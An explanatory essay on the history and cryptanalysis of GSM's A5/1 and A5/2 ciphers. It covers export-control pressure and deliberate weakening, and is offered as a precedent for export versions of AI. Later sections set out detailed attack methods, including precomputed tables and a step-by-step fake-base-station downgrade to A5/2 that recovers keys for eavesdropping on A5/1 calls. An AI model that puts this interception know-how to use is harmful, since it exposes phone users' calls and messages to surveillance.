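# GSM's weakened A5 ciphers as a precedent for weakened export versions of AI

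## What were GSM's A5 ciphers, and who wanted them weak?

GSM is the second-generation (2G) digital mobile phone standard. European telephone administrations and manufacturers designed it in the 1980s, the first networks opened in 1991, and operators later took it to most of the world. Anyone with a radio scanner could listen to calls on earlier analogue phones, so GSM's designers added encryption, using a family of ciphers called A5. A5/1, the stronger of the two original ciphers, went first to Western Europe. A5/2, a deliberately weaker cipher for export, followed a few years later. Researchers broke both between 1999 and 2009. The episode is relevant to AI policy because some AI developers now offer a version of a system with certain abilities blocked, and a fuller version to selected users.

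### What the ciphers protected

A5 encrypts only the radio link between a phone and its base station. Beyond the base station, a call travels through the operator's network without that protection, much as a landline call does, so police with a warrant could listen at the operator. The cipher hindered eavesdroppers who could not ask the operator, such as criminals, private snoops and foreign intelligence services. The designers aimed only to make radio traffic no easier to tap than an ordinary fixed line, the requirement given in the *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996) from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which took over the GSM standard.

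Both ciphers are stream ciphers, which stretch a key, a short secret string of bits shared by the phone and the network, into a much longer string called the keystream. The phone combines the keystream with the message bit by bit. A 1 in the keystream flips the message bit, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. The base station produces the same keystream from the same key and flips the bits back. According to Racal Research's *GSM System Security Study* (1988), a British firm's confidential study that later leaked, the cipher has to produce 228 bits, 114 for each direction, in every 4.6-millisecond frame of radio traffic. The cipher uses the frame's number along with the key, so the keystream changes from frame to frame. The phone's SIM card computes a new key whenever the network checks the subscriber's identity, using a permanent secret on the card and a random number from the network.

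An eavesdropper who knows the cipher but not the key can try keys until one produces sensible speech. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. The difficulty depends on the effective key length, the number of bits an attacker has to guess, which may be smaller than the stated length. The times below assume a machine that tests a billion keys a second.

| Bits to guess | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Place in the GSM story |
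|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | Real strength of GEA-1, a GSM data cipher of 1998 |
| 48 | 281 trillion | 3 days | Reported British wish for A5/1 |
| 54 | 18 quadrillion | 7 months | Effective key with GSM's early standard key generator |
| 64 | 18 quintillion | 585 years | Stated key length of A5/1 and A5/2 |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years | Reported first proposal for A5/1 |

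These are the attacker's worst cases. A flaw in the cipher itself can cut the work much further.

Western governments in the 1980s treated strong encryption much like arms. Their signals agencies relied on intercepting other countries' communications, and good ciphers on the open market would have deprived them of sources. The United States and its allies coordinated export controls through a committee called COCOM, which restricted sales of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc, and each member also had its own export law. France controlled even domestic use. According to *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021), until the late 1990s anyone who wanted to use, supply, import or export encryption for confidentiality there needed the prime minister's authorisation, and the government did not publish its criteria. GSM's planners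 proposed to build encryption into every customer's phone and sell the phones across borders.

### Two ciphers for two markets

Jøsang, Miralabé and Dallot (2015), in *Vulnerability by Design in Mobile Network Security*, date A5/1 to 1987, as do many other accounts. ETSI dated the cipher's design and approval to 1988–89. The later date seems more likely for the final choice, because Racal Research was still comparing three candidates in June 1988, one French, one Swedish and one British. The French candidate loaded a 64-bit key into three registers, as the deployed cipher does. This fits a 1994 post to several internet newsgroups, *A5*, in which the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson said the deployed algorithm was a French design.

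Sources disagree more about the date of A5/2. Jøsang and colleagues give 1989. ETSI recorded that its Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE) began work in November 1992 and delivered the specification on 31 March 1993, two months early, because the need had become more urgent. ETSI's account is probably more reliable, since its own group did the work and it recorded details such as the budget of 15.75 man-months. The later date also fits Anderson's recollection of a fuss in 1993 over whether GSM phones could be exported to the Middle East, the kind of problem A5/2 was meant to solve. The 1989 date may reflect an earlier plan or confusion with A5/1.

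As for its purpose, some later accounts have A5/2 made for countries that restricted *imports* of encryption. ETSI wrote the opposite: as GSM spread, it was running into various countries' restrictions on the *export* of products with cryptographic features. Nor was A5/2 chiefly a cipher for the Eastern bloc. ETSI's report reproduces the distribution policy that the GSM operators' group adopted in March 1993, and the policy sorts the world as follows:

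- Members of CEPT, the conference of European postal and telephone administrations, and full members of COCOM could use A5/1.
- Countries on COCOM's proscribed list mostly could not have GSM at all. A few might get it with encryption irreversibly disabled.
- Operators anywhere else would get A5/2.

So the weak cipher was for the many countries that were neither allies nor embargoed. Each operator could put only its permitted cipher into its base stations, but future phones were to support A5/1, A5/2 and no encryption, so that the same handset could be sold everywhere with few controls.

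ETSI's report on A5/2 strongly implies that the cipher was weak, although ETSI never called it that. The evaluators reported that their mathematical analysis had found nothing an eavesdropper could use in practice, but they kept the evaluation secret. A5/2 takes a 64-bit key, the same as A5/1, yet the requirements demanded a cipher that European export controls would allow into places where A5/1 could not go. SAGE's members cleared the result with six national authorities before release. Since the keys are the same length, the difference has to lie in how well each cipher uses its key. A text archived by Packet Storm, a security website, describes the plan more bluntly, as a "watered down" algorithm for equipment bound for controlled areas. It remains unclear how weak the authorities required A5/2 to be, and whether anyone wrote the figure down.

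### The evidence of pressure

We can therefore be fairly confident that A5/2 was weak by design. Intelligence agencies may also have limited the strength of A5/1, the cipher for their own citizens, but the evidence for that is mostly testimony.

The earliest evidence is hearsay from Anderson, who named no source beyond "my spies". He wrote in June 1994 that the signals agencies of the NATO countries had fought a "terrific row" in the mid-1980s over how strong GSM's encryption should be. West Germany wanted it strong because of its long border with the Eastern bloc, and the others did not. He added that officials who used to say A5 was too strong to disclose had recently begun saying it was too weak to disclose, since discussion might harm exports. He also said that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had stopped a researcher's talk on breaking A5 at the last minute. If he was right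 about the talk, GCHQ cared about A5 in 1994, but this doesn't show what it did in the 1980s.

Twenty years later, men who had worked on the standard gave their recollections under their own names in *Sources* (2014), Arild Færaas's article for the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten. Jan Arild Audestad, of the Norwegian operator Telenor, said that the group had first proposed a 128-bit key, expecting it to stay secure for 15 years. The British then asked for 48 bits. "We were very surprised," he said, according to The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* (2014). The West Germans objected because they wanted protection against East German spying, and the parties settled on an effective 54 bits.

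Peter van der Arend, from the Netherlands, recalled the bargaining in more detail. According to *GSM. Insecure by Political Design*, a blog post by the company World-Text, he said the British raised their offer two bits at a time and refused to go past 54 bits. He argued against this but lost the others' support, and he was still angry about it. He also said the British wanted to ensure they could surveil a certain Asian country, which he did not name. Another blog post, *How GCHQ kept the world’s cellphones insecure* (2014), includes the same remark but does not name the speaker.

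Thomas Haug, who chaired the committee that standardised GSM, said a British delegate had told him that the secret services wanted weaker security so that they could eavesdrop more easily. This is the most quoted line of the affair, but Haug was repeating what the delegate told him and could not confirm what the services wanted. Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK* reports that Michel Mouly, another member of the team, told Aftenposten that other countries had also been involved. He would say only that they were "not Western European".

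The witnesses were recalling events from some 25 years earlier, and they spoke to one newspaper a few months after Edward Snowden's leaks had put phone surveillance in the news. They had some interest in explaining why their cipher had failed, and they may have compared notes over the years. But they come from several countries, and Audestad and van der Arend describe the same bargaining ending at the same unusual number. The German position they describe also matches what Anderson had posted two decades earlier. I would be surprised if the British had not pushed for a shorter key. I am less certain of their motive, though it is hard to think of an innocent reason to want 48 bits. Neither The Local nor Computing carried a British reply.

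*Report to SMG Plenary* (2000), from 3GPP, the body that now maintains the standard, is the closest thing to official confirmation. In it, GSM's own security committee asked for a new cipher, A5/3, and said that A5/1 had an effective key of less than 64 bits because it dated from a time "when stronger algorithms were not exportable". The committee blamed export law and did not mention Britain, but the two explanations can both be true. A phone made in one Western European country and sold in another is an export, so even a purely European cipher had to satisfy several national laws, which governments wrote largely to keep foreign traffic readable.

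### The ten zero bits

The key is 64 bits long, but ten of those bits are always zero, which leaves 54 bits and gives an attacker 1,024 times fewer keys to try. Audestad, quoted in Computing, describes this arrangement as the negotiated compromise.

Technical accounts instead trace the zeros to early versions of COMP128, the SIM card algorithm that generates the key. A5/1 itself accepts all 64 bits. Racal Research noted that COMP128 was a German proposal, and an operator could replace it with its own algorithm as long as the inputs and outputs had the right length. These details fit poorly with Audestad's story. Negotiators who wanted to limit every network to 54 bits would more naturally have built the limit into A5, which all networks had to share, than into a part that any operator could replace. It is also odd that the weakness was in a proposal from the country that supposedly fought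 for strength.

The accounts fit together if the delegates agreed on the strength of the key and left the standard key generator to deliver it. Neither ETSI's report nor the leaked Racal extracts record such an instruction, so the link between the bargain and the zeros rests on Audestad's memory. The location did have one practical effect. Operators could replace COMP128 by issuing new SIM cards, as Jøsang and colleagues point out, whereas A5 sat in the hardware of handsets and base stations around the world. A later version of COMP128 duly restored the ten bits. (Jøsang and colleagues give the compromise as 56 bits, citing the Aftenposten article, but the article's own figure is 54.)

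### GEA-1, a weakness that ETSI admitted

GEA-1, a later cipher from the same standards body, is better evidence of deliberate weakening. SAGE designed it in 1998 to encrypt GPRS, GSM's mobile data service. The design criteria in ETSI's *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage of the GSM GPRS Encryption* (1998) required the algorithm to be "generally exportable" and as strong as possible within that limit. In an interview for CASA's *Security With an In-Built Vulnerability*, Christof Beierle described the task as making the cipher "just weak enough to get through, but not too weak either".

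Beierle and colleagues obtained the secret GEA-1 algorithm from an anonymous source and found that its 64-bit key gave only 40-bit security. GEA-1 keeps its state in three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits, and fills all three from one 64-bit seed that it computes from the key. The 31-bit and 33-bit registers hold 64 bits between them, so they should have close to 2^64 possible joint starting states, but they have only 2^40. An attacker can tabulate the remaining register in advance, try each of those 2^40 states and work back to the key. With 65 bits of known keystream, the search took the researchers 25 minutes on a cluster of four 64-core processors.

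To test whether the 24-bit loss could have been an accident, the team kept the register lengths and the loading procedure and drew the feedback wiring of the two registers at random, a million times. In 998,027 of the draws, the pair lost fewer than five bits. Beyond five bits, each further bit lost was roughly four times rarer than the one before. The largest loss was nine bits, far below 24, and it occurred only five times. One could dispute the test's assumption that honest designers would have picked their wiring more or less at random, but ETSI did not. "We followed export control regulations that limited the strength of GEA-1," a spokesperson said, according to Vice's *Bombshell Report Finds Phone Network Encryption Was Deliberately Weakened*.

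This gives reason to doubt ETSI's assurances about A5/2, though it does not prove what a British delegate said in the 1980s. SAGE's evaluators also passed GEA-1, as providing an adequate level of security in its operational context, even though it contained a weakness that ETSI later attributed to export rules. SAGE's clean evaluation of A5/2 five years earlier is therefore poor evidence that A5/2 was sound. GEA-1 also stayed in phones after the reason for weakening it was gone. The standards barred it from new phones in 2013, but *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (Ruhr University Bochum, 2021) reported that researchers still found it in then-current Android and iOS smartphones. In 2023, researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue described a similar weakness in TEA1, the export cipher of the TETRA police radio standard, that reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits.

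### Did the agencies listen in?

Evidence that agencies wanted weak ciphers doesn't show that they exploited them. A file that Snowden leaked in 2013 states that the American National Security Agency (NSA) "can process encrypted A5/1". By then outsiders had been publishing attacks on A5/1 for years, so the file doesn't show whether the agency needed the key shortened by ten bits to break the cipher, or when it first did so. Computing named weak A5/1 encryption as one reason the NSA found it easy to bug the German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, but offered no evidence of how the agency had done it. The leaked line doesn't cover A5/2, and the case that agencies exploited A5/2 is inferred from the export policy and from how easily that cipher was later broken.

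## How did A5/1 work, and how was it broken?

A5/1's designers built it for cheap chips, and its full description fits on a page. It consists of three rows of bits and a rule that determines which rows shift. The details below come from *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC* (Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner, 2000), which first showed how an ordinary computer could recover a key during a call.

### The algorithm

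The three rows are shift registers, R1, R2 and R3. Together they hold 64 bits, which are the cipher's entire internal state. When a register moves, every bit shifts up one place, the top bit drops out and a new bit enters at the bottom. The new bit is the XOR ("exclusive or") of the bits at a few fixed positions called taps. XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Register | Length | Tapped positions (counting from 0) | Clocking bit |
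|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 19 bits | 13, 16, 17, 18 | 8 |
| R2 | 22 bits | 20, 21 | 10 |
| R3 | 23 bits | 7, 20, 21, 22 | 10 |

For every frame of radio traffic, the phone and the base station each do the following:

1. They set the registers to zero and move all three 64 times, XORing one bit of the key into the bottom of each register every time.
2. They move all three another 22 times and mix in the 22-bit frame number in the same way. The frame number is public.
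3. They run the cipher for 100 steps under the majority rule and throw the output away.
4. They run it for 228 more steps under the majority rule and keep one bit from each, which gives 114 bits of keystream for each direction.

Each of the three registers has a clocking bit near its middle. Under the majority rule, a register moves only if its clocking bit matches the majority value of the three. Two or three registers therefore move at each step, and any one register moves three-quarters of the time.

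Suppose the clocking bits are 1 in R1, 0 in R2 and 1 in R3. The majority is 1, so R1 and R3 move and R2 stays still. If R1's tapped bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, their XOR is 1, so a 1 enters at the bottom, and the 1 at position 17 moves to the top. If R3's tapped bits are 0, 1, 1 and 0, their XOR is 0, so a 0 enters at the bottom, and the 1 at position 21 moves to the top. If R2's top bit is 0, the three top bits are now 1, 0 and 1. Their XOR is 0, which becomes one bit of keystream.

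The registers' uneven movement provides nearly all of A5/1's security. If every register moved at every step, each output bit would be a fixed XOR of key bits and frame-number bits, and anyone with about 64 bits of keystream could find the key by solving simultaneous equations. Under the majority rule, an attacker doesn't know which registers moved at each step.

### How the design got out

The organizations behind GSM kept the algorithm secret, but every handset contained a copy. An approximate description leaked in 1994. That year, Ross Anderson and Michael Roe proposed an attack that guesses the 41 bits of R1 and R2, then works out R3 from the keystream. Because the clocking is uncertain, the attacker must make some extra guesses, bringing the total to about 2^45. Biryukov and colleagues estimated that a PC from 2000 would need more than a month to find one key this way.

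In a 1997 paper, Jovan Golić cut the search to about 2^40 steps, but each step required solving a system of linear equations, so the attack was probably no faster on a PC. He also described a way to replace most of the computation with a table prepared in advance, but this needed either 64 terabytes of disk or a phone call lasting more than three hours.

In 1999, Marc Briceno recovered the exact designs of A5/1 and A5/2 from a GSM phone. The GSM organisation confirmed to Biryukov and colleagues that Briceno's description of A5/1 was correct. From then on, any cryptographer could test attacks against the real cipher.

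### Trading memory for time

An attacker with some known keystream would need far too long to try all 2^64 states until one produced it, and no disk is big enough to store every state in advance with its output. Biryukov and colleagues started from Golić's compromise, which is to store only some of the states and wait for the cipher to pass through one of them.

The cipher enters a new state at every step, and the next few dozen output bits are usually enough to identify it. Each overlapping stretch of known keystream is therefore a separate sample of the cipher's state. If the attacker has stored *a* of the *n* possible states, each sample has an *a*/*n* chance of matching one, and *b* samples should produce about *ab*/*n* matches, so an attacker with more samples can store fewer states. This is the birthday paradox, which also explains why two people in a fairly small group often share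 a birthday.

With the hardware available in 2000, *a* could be about 2^35, and a two-minute call supplied about 2^22 samples. Their product is about 2^57, while *n* is 2^64, so the attacker had only about a 1 in 128 chance of a match. Three features of A5/1 let the team close most of that gap.

One weakness the attack exploited was the position of A5/1's clocking bits. Looking up four million samples on disk, at six milliseconds each, would take seven hours, so the team stored and looked up only "special" states, whose output begins with a chosen 16-bit pattern. Only one state in 65,536 qualifies. With a better cipher, an attacker would have to find these states by trial and error, which would make the preparation take 65,536 times as much work. In A5/1, the clocking bits are so far from the top bits that the two don't affect each other for about 16 steps. An attacker can therefore choose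 the clocking bits first and then fill in the rest to force the pattern, producing all 2^48 special states with no wasted attempts.

The majority rule also makes states merge. Up to four states can lead to the same next state, and some states have no predecessor. The team traced 100 million random states backwards and found that about 85% had no ancestor at the right distance that could have been the start of a frame. A real call would never reach those states at the point where the attacker looks. A few others had more than 26,000 such ancestors and would turn up far more often than average, so the team filled the disk with the most common states.

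Finally, the cipher restarts from the key every 4.6 milliseconds, so a matched state is at most a few hundred steps from the start of its frame. The attacker runs the cipher backwards, which leaves about 70 candidates for the starting state, and removes the known frame number from each. Because the loading stage used only XOR, simple equations then give a possible key for each candidate, and the attacker tests these keys against the next frame to find the right one.

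### The odds of a match

The paper's own figures for a two-minute call give the following:

- **Frames:** 120 seconds at 4.6 milliseconds each is about 26,087 frames.
- **Special states seen:** the pattern can begin at 177 usable positions in a frame, and it appears at any one of them with a chance of 1 in 65,536. So the attacker should see 26,087 × 177 / 65,536, or about 71 special states. Looking them up takes 0.4 seconds.
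- **Expected matches:** the disk holds 2^35 of the 2^48 special states, with 12,500 ancestors each on average, against 177 for a special state picked at random. This gives 71 × (2^35 / 2^48) × (12,500 / 177), or about 0.61.

With randomly chosen states on the disk, the expected number of matches would be about 0.009. Biryukov and colleagues call a match "quite likely" when the expected number is 0.61. If the frames are independent, that gives about a 46% chance of at least one match, and a four-minute call raises the chance to about 70%. Each entry took five bytes, so the table fitted on two 73-gigabyte disks, the largest then sold for PCs. The final computation took about a second.

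A second variant needs only about two seconds of keystream but takes several minutes of computation. It uses the first special state that appears in the call, even though the disk probably doesn't hold that state. The method adapts a technique that Martin Hellman published in 1980. During preparation, the attacker runs the cipher from a special state and treats the 48 bits after the pattern as the name of another special state. Repeating this about 4,096 times makes a chain, and the disk stores only its two ends. During the attack, the attacker applies the same rule to the bits seen in the call until reaching a stored end, then goes to the start of that chain and runs it forward to find the state that produced those bits.

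For this variant, the number of stored entries times the square root of the number of steps must equal the number of states. With 2^48 special states and 2^36 entries, the work is 2^24 steps, or about 17 million. Without the shortcut to special states, the work would be 2^56 steps with the same storage. The tables take up about 300 gigabytes.

Both variants need about 2^48 (281 trillion) steps of precomputation, which an attacker does only once and can spread over many machines. Biryukov and colleagues tested the attacks on real implementations but ran only a sample of the precomputation. They also tried other clocking rules and were surprised to find that the majority rule resisted the first variant better than the alternatives. This is weak evidence against the idea that someone chose the rule to make this attack possible.

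The main practical obstacle was obtaining the keystream. These are known-plaintext attacks, so to get two seconds of keystream, an eavesdropper has to know every bit the phone sent in that time, including the digitised speech. Biryukov and colleagues deliberately did not address how an eavesdropper would learn those bits. In 2003, Barkan, Biham and Keller described an attack that did not require known plaintext, but it needed a very large precomputation, and operators kept using A5/1.

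### Public tables

By 2008 the remaining barrier to breaking A5/1 was mostly money. *Breaking GSM with rainbow Tables* (Meyer, 2011) reports that two engineers at the hardware maker Pico Computing said they could break GSM encryption in 30 seconds with precomputed tables and $200,000 of equipment. A hacker group, The Hacker's Choice, also announced tables but never released them. The German cryptographer Karsten Nohl wanted a public demonstration that would push operators to upgrade.

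Nohl and Krißler (2009), in *Subverting the security base of GSM*, asked volunteers to compute the tables together. They estimated that a full code book, listing every state with its output, would fill 128 petabytes and take one PC more than 100,000 years. (The storage figure fits a list of 2^54 entries of eight bytes. A list of all 2^64 states would be about a thousand times larger.)

The project stored chains, much as the second attack of 2000 had done, and used no new flaw in principle. It combined the chains with rainbow tables, which change the chaining rule at intervals so that two chains that collide soon separate again. The team ran the computations on graphics cards. It also exploited the 100 steps that GSM discards. States merge during those steps until only about 15% of them remain possible, so the tables could omit the rest. *Attacking phone privacy* (Nohl, 2010) put the gain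 at about thirtyfold.

In December 2009, Nohl and Paget, in *GSM*, a talk at a hacker congress in Berlin, reported three months of computation on 40 machines with graphics cards. Volunteers were already sharing the resulting tables over BitTorrent. Willis (2010), in *GSM encryption crack made public*, describes a complete two-terabyte set, but the speakers were still asking for more tables in their slides, so the set was probably unfinished. A two-terabyte set, 1.7 terabytes compressed, was ready in 2010. Computing it took four newer graphics cards about a month and 850 kilowatt-hours, roughly an American household's monthly electricity use. With it, Nohl could find a key in about five seconds, with a success rate of almost 90%.

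The tables also needed far less plaintext, which GSM's control messages supplied. Many of the encrypted control messages between phones and base stations are predictable, including empty filler frames, acknowledgements that are mostly padding, and system information that the network repeats about once a second. XORing the expected message with the encrypted one gives keystream, and 64 consecutive bits are enough for a lookup. The standard's maintainers had already specified random padding to counter such attacks. Nohl wrote in 2010 that few networks used it, although the changes to base stations were small.

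Before the tables came out, the GSM Association (GSMA), which represents mobile operators, had called the research "a long way from being a practical attack on GSM". It argued that an eavesdropper would still have to find and record the right call, which required a radio receiver and complex software. It added that operators could quickly reconfigure their networks if necessary, and that the stronger cipher A5/3 was being phased in. Nohl and Paget answered that open-source projects could supply the missing parts. Willis reports that they also pointed out that no carrier was using A5/3.

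The GSMA was right that a table of cipher states can't intercept a call on its own. But at the same congress a year later, Nohl and Sylvain Munaut demonstrated the whole process, from recording a call to playing it back, and recovered the key in about 20 seconds.

### A fixed cipher and falling costs

Some of the progress between 2000 and 2010 came from better methods, but much of it came from cheaper hardware. Gendrullis, Novotny and Rupp (2008), in *A Real-World Attack Breaking A5/1 within Hours*, used a special-purpose machine to search for the cipher's state directly, without a large table.

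| Attack | Known keystream | Preparation | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biryukov and colleagues, first variant | 2 minutes | 2^48 steps, 146 gigabytes | 1 second |
| Biryukov and colleagues, second variant | 2 seconds | 2^48 steps, about 300 gigabytes | Several minutes |
| Gendrullis and colleagues | 64 bits | No large table | 7 hours on average |
| Nohl, 2010 tables | Two predictable messages | 1 month on four graphics cards, 2 terabytes | 5 seconds |

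The ten key bits that GSM's early key generator set to zero made no difference to these attacks, because all four recover the contents of the registers, which hold 64 bits however long the key is. The overall size of the key and registers mattered much more. If the designers had accepted the 128-bit key that Audestad remembers and built registers to match, tables like Nohl's would have been impractically large.

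A cipher that is just strong enough when it goes on sale will probably be too weak before the equipment wears out. A5/1's designers fixed its strength in the late 1980s, when few outside governments could have attempted a computation of 2^48 steps. Twenty years later, gamers owned hardware that could do it, and the cipher hadn't changed. Operators couldn't strengthen it with a software update, and according to Nohl, rolling out A5/3 cost enough that no major operator had done so by 2010, eight years after it was specified.

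### The NSA document and the end of 2G

The NSA could break A5/1 before the public tables existed. One entry in its *GMS Classification Guide* (2013), which Snowden leaked, rates the agency's ability to process A5/1 traffic without knowing the key as top secret. The American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU (2013), which hosts the guide, dates it to September 2006, three years before Nohl's announcement. The entry gives no method, cost or scale.

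UPI (2013) reported that most of the world's mobile networks still relied on 2G when the file became public in December 2013. The cryptographer Matthew Blaze told reporters that other countries' intelligence services had presumably learned to do the same. David Wagner, a co-author of the 2000 attack, compared A5/1 to a 30-year-old car without modern safety features.

Operators are now retiring A5/1 mainly by closing 2G networks, usually to save energy and free up radio spectrum. T-Mobile, the last major American carrier with 2G, switched it off on 3 August 2026, according to Schenck's *End of an era* (2026). Europe is slower. Hale's *O2 to begin UK 2G switchoff in 2029* (2026) reports that O2 will begin its British shutdown that year, although 2G carries just 0.5% of its traffic. Belgian operators plan to finish theirs in 2029. Worldwide, 139 operators had completed or planned a 2G shutdown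 by August 2026, but only 56 had finished, according to *174 operators in 67 markets have started 3G switch-offs*, from the industry association GSA. The GSMA's *The Mobile Economy 2026* (2026) forecasts that 2G will fall to 1% of mobile connections by 2030. These figures don't show which ciphers the networks use. Some of the remaining 2G networks use A5/3, and it is unclear how many still use A5/1.

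Phone owners can turn off 2G themselves, without waiting for their operator to act. Many Android phones have a switch for this, which the Android Open Source Project renamed "2G network protection" in Android 16. iPhones turn it off in Lockdown Mode, a setting for people who expect targeted attacks. Turning off 2G is useful even where faster networks are available, because an attacker can sometimes force a modern phone back onto 2G.

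## How did the export cipher A5/2 endanger phones that used A5/1?

The vast majority of GSM phones could run both A5/1 and A5/2, so their owners could roam onto networks in export markets. Both ciphers used the same secret key. An attacker who got a phone to switch briefly to A5/2 could recover that key and decrypt the phone's A5/1 calls, even if the phone's operator had never used A5/2.

### How A5/2 differs from A5/1

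A5/2 keeps A5/1's three shift registers, with the same lengths and taps, and adds a fourth register of 17 bits, R4. The designers reused A5/1's parts to save hardware in the phone, according to *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (Barkan, Biham and Keller, 2003). In A5/1, the three registers control one another's movement. In A5/2, R4 controls them instead. Each of the three registers is assigned one bit of R4 and moves when that bit agrees with the majority of the three assigned bits. R4 itself moves at every step.

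The fourth register, R4, enlarges the internal state to 81 bits but makes the cipher much weaker. After loading the key and the frame number, A5/2 sets one bit in each register to 1. That leaves 16 unknown bits in R4, or 65,536 possible values, which a computer can try almost instantly. For each guess, the attacker knows how many times every other register has moved, information that A5/1 hides.

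The designers made A5/2's output a little more complicated by XORing the top bits of R1, R2 and R3 with three majority values, one taken from each register, to produce each keystream bit. But the majority of three bits *a*, *b* and *c* is *ab* ⊕ *bc* ⊕ *ca*, where ⊕ means XOR. So once the attacker has guessed R4, every keystream bit gives an equation that contains only single unknown bits and products of two unknown bits.

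### The 1999 attack

Ian Goldberg, David Wagner and Lucky Green broke A5/2 in 1999, as soon as Briceno had recovered its design. Their attack relies on the cipher forcing one bit of R4 to 1, which overwrites one bit of the frame number. Two frames whose numbers differ only in that bit therefore start with the same R4, and their registers move in the same pattern.

The attacker XORs the two keystreams together, which removes the products. Suppose the first frame's equation contains *xy*, and the change in frame number flips *x* in the second frame. The second equation contains (*x* ⊕ 1)*y*, which equals *xy* ⊕ *y*. XORing the two leaves only *y*. The resulting equations are linear, so a computer can solve them by Gaussian elimination.

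A pair of frames gives 114 equations in 61 unknown bits. The attacker uses the 53 spare equations to check the guess of R4, and a wrong guess usually fails after about two checks. In the 2008 journal version of their paper, Barkan and colleagues said the search takes a few milliseconds on a 2 GHz PC, after a few minutes of preparation. In *Re: cracking GSM A5/1*, Gilmore (1999) quoted Green as saying that a custom chip could do it in five clock cycles.

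In a 2003 mailing-list thread, *Code breakers crack GSM cellphone encryption*, one participant described A5/2 as equivalent to 40-bit DES, a weakened form of an older, well-studied cipher. Another replied that 17 bits was closer. At a billion keys a second, trying every 17-bit key takes about a tenth of a millisecond, while trying every 40-bit key takes about 18 minutes. If governments had asked for something like 40 bits, A5/2 was much weaker than they had asked for.

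The attack requires two frames exactly 1,326 frames apart, or about six seconds. Only half of all frames can serve as the first of the pair, so the attacker may have to wait up to twelve seconds. The attacker also has to know how the unencrypted contents of the two frames differ, which is hard for speech. The 1999 result showed that A5/2 was a very poor cipher, but an operator could still argue that nobody would manage the attack on a real call.

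### Breaking A5/2 from the signal alone

Barkan, Biham and Keller removed both requirements in 2003. They first found a way to use any four frames. They kept the products in the equations and treated each one as a separate unknown, a method called linearisation. Each product pairs bits from the same register, so there are 655 unknowns, made up of 61 register bits and 594 products. Four frames give 456 equations. The equations from all four frames can use the same unknowns because the frame numbers are public and the attacker can calculate how each number changes the registers' starting contents.

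In the team's experiments, about 450 independent equations were always enough to find the 61 register bits, which are all the attacker needs. Solving for all 655 unknowns would normally take at least 655 equations. The attacker then runs the loading stage backwards to get the key. A simple version of the attack took about 40 minutes on an 800 MHz PC, mostly to solve a separate system of equations for each guess of R4. The attacker can do this work in advance because the form of the equations doesn't depend on the call.

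The team then used GSM's error correction to remove the need for known plaintext. Radio links garble some bits, so the phone adds redundant bits that let the receiver correct the errors. Most systems encrypt a message first and add the redundancy afterwards. GSM adds the redundancy first, which works because a stream cipher handles each bit separately, so one garbled bit is still only one wrong bit after decryption. But this order also means that the message has a known structure when it is encrypted.

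A toy code shows why this matters. For every two message bits, it adds a third bit equal to their XOR, so the three bits always XOR to 0. Let the keystream be 0, 1, 0, which XORs to 1. There are four possible messages:

| Message | With the extra bit | After encryption | XOR of the encrypted bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 |
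| 1 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 |

The eavesdropper sees only the encrypted bits and can't tell which message the phone sent. But the last column is the same for all four messages, because the message cancels out. So the eavesdropper learns that the three keystream bits XOR to 1, an equation in keystream bits alone.

GSM's real code does this on a larger scale. On the control channels phones use at the start of a call, it turns 184 message bits into 456 and spreads them over four frames. That gives the attacker 272 equations (456 − 184). Two such messages give 544, more than the about 450 needed.

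The eight frames contain about 37 milliseconds of signal, but on a control channel that several phones share, they may take up to a quarter of a second to arrive. In the team's simulations, a PC then found the key in under a second. The 2003 version needed about five and a half hours of one-time preparation and less than 500 megabytes of memory. The fast attacks on A5/1 from 2000 needed far more preparation and still depended on known plaintext. When reception is poor, the journal version's method can fill in ten unreadable bits with about three and a half times the normal computation, while trying every combination would multiply the computation by about a thousand.

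### One key for every cipher

The weaknesses described so far endangered only customers whose networks used A5/2. The rest of the 2003 paper shows how GSM's call set-up procedure extended the danger to everyone else.

When the network checks a phone's identity, the SIM card uses a random number from the network to compute both a reply and the session key. The calculation doesn't depend on the cipher, so the key is the same for A5/1, A5/2 and A5/3. The phone lists the ciphers it supports and uses whichever one the network picks. The network doesn't have to prove its own identity, so anyone with the right radio equipment can pose as a base station.

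An attacker can combine these features to listen to a call on an A5/1 network while it takes place:

1. The attacker lures the phone to a fake base station and poses as the phone to the real network.
2. The real network sends its random number. The attacker passes it to the phone and holds back the phone's reply.
3. The attacker orders the phone to start encrypting with A5/2. The phone sends an encrypted acknowledgement and, hearing nothing back, sends it again.
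4. From these two messages, the attacker finds the key in less than a second.
5. The attacker now forwards the reply. The network accepts it and asks for A5/1, and the attacker encrypts with A5/1 under the correct key.

The network is unlikely to detect the delay, since the standard allows a phone 12 seconds to reply. With the key, the attacker can also alter text messages, take over the call or make calls at the victim's expense.

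Recorded A5/1 calls were vulnerable too. The network sent its random number unencrypted, so an eavesdropper could record it along with the call. Perhaps years later and in another country, the attacker could use a fake base station to send the same number to the same phone and order it to use A5/2. The SIM card would produce the same key as before, and the attacker could break A5/2 to recover the key and decrypt the recording. GSM's mobile data service used a separate random number and different ciphers, but an attacker could replay that number as if for a voice call and recover the data key through A5/2.

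A fake base station can order the phone not to encrypt, which exposes whatever the phone sends to that station but doesn't reveal the session key. The attacker can get the key by making the phone use A5/2 instead, and can then read old recordings or hold an encrypted conversation with the real network in the victim's name.

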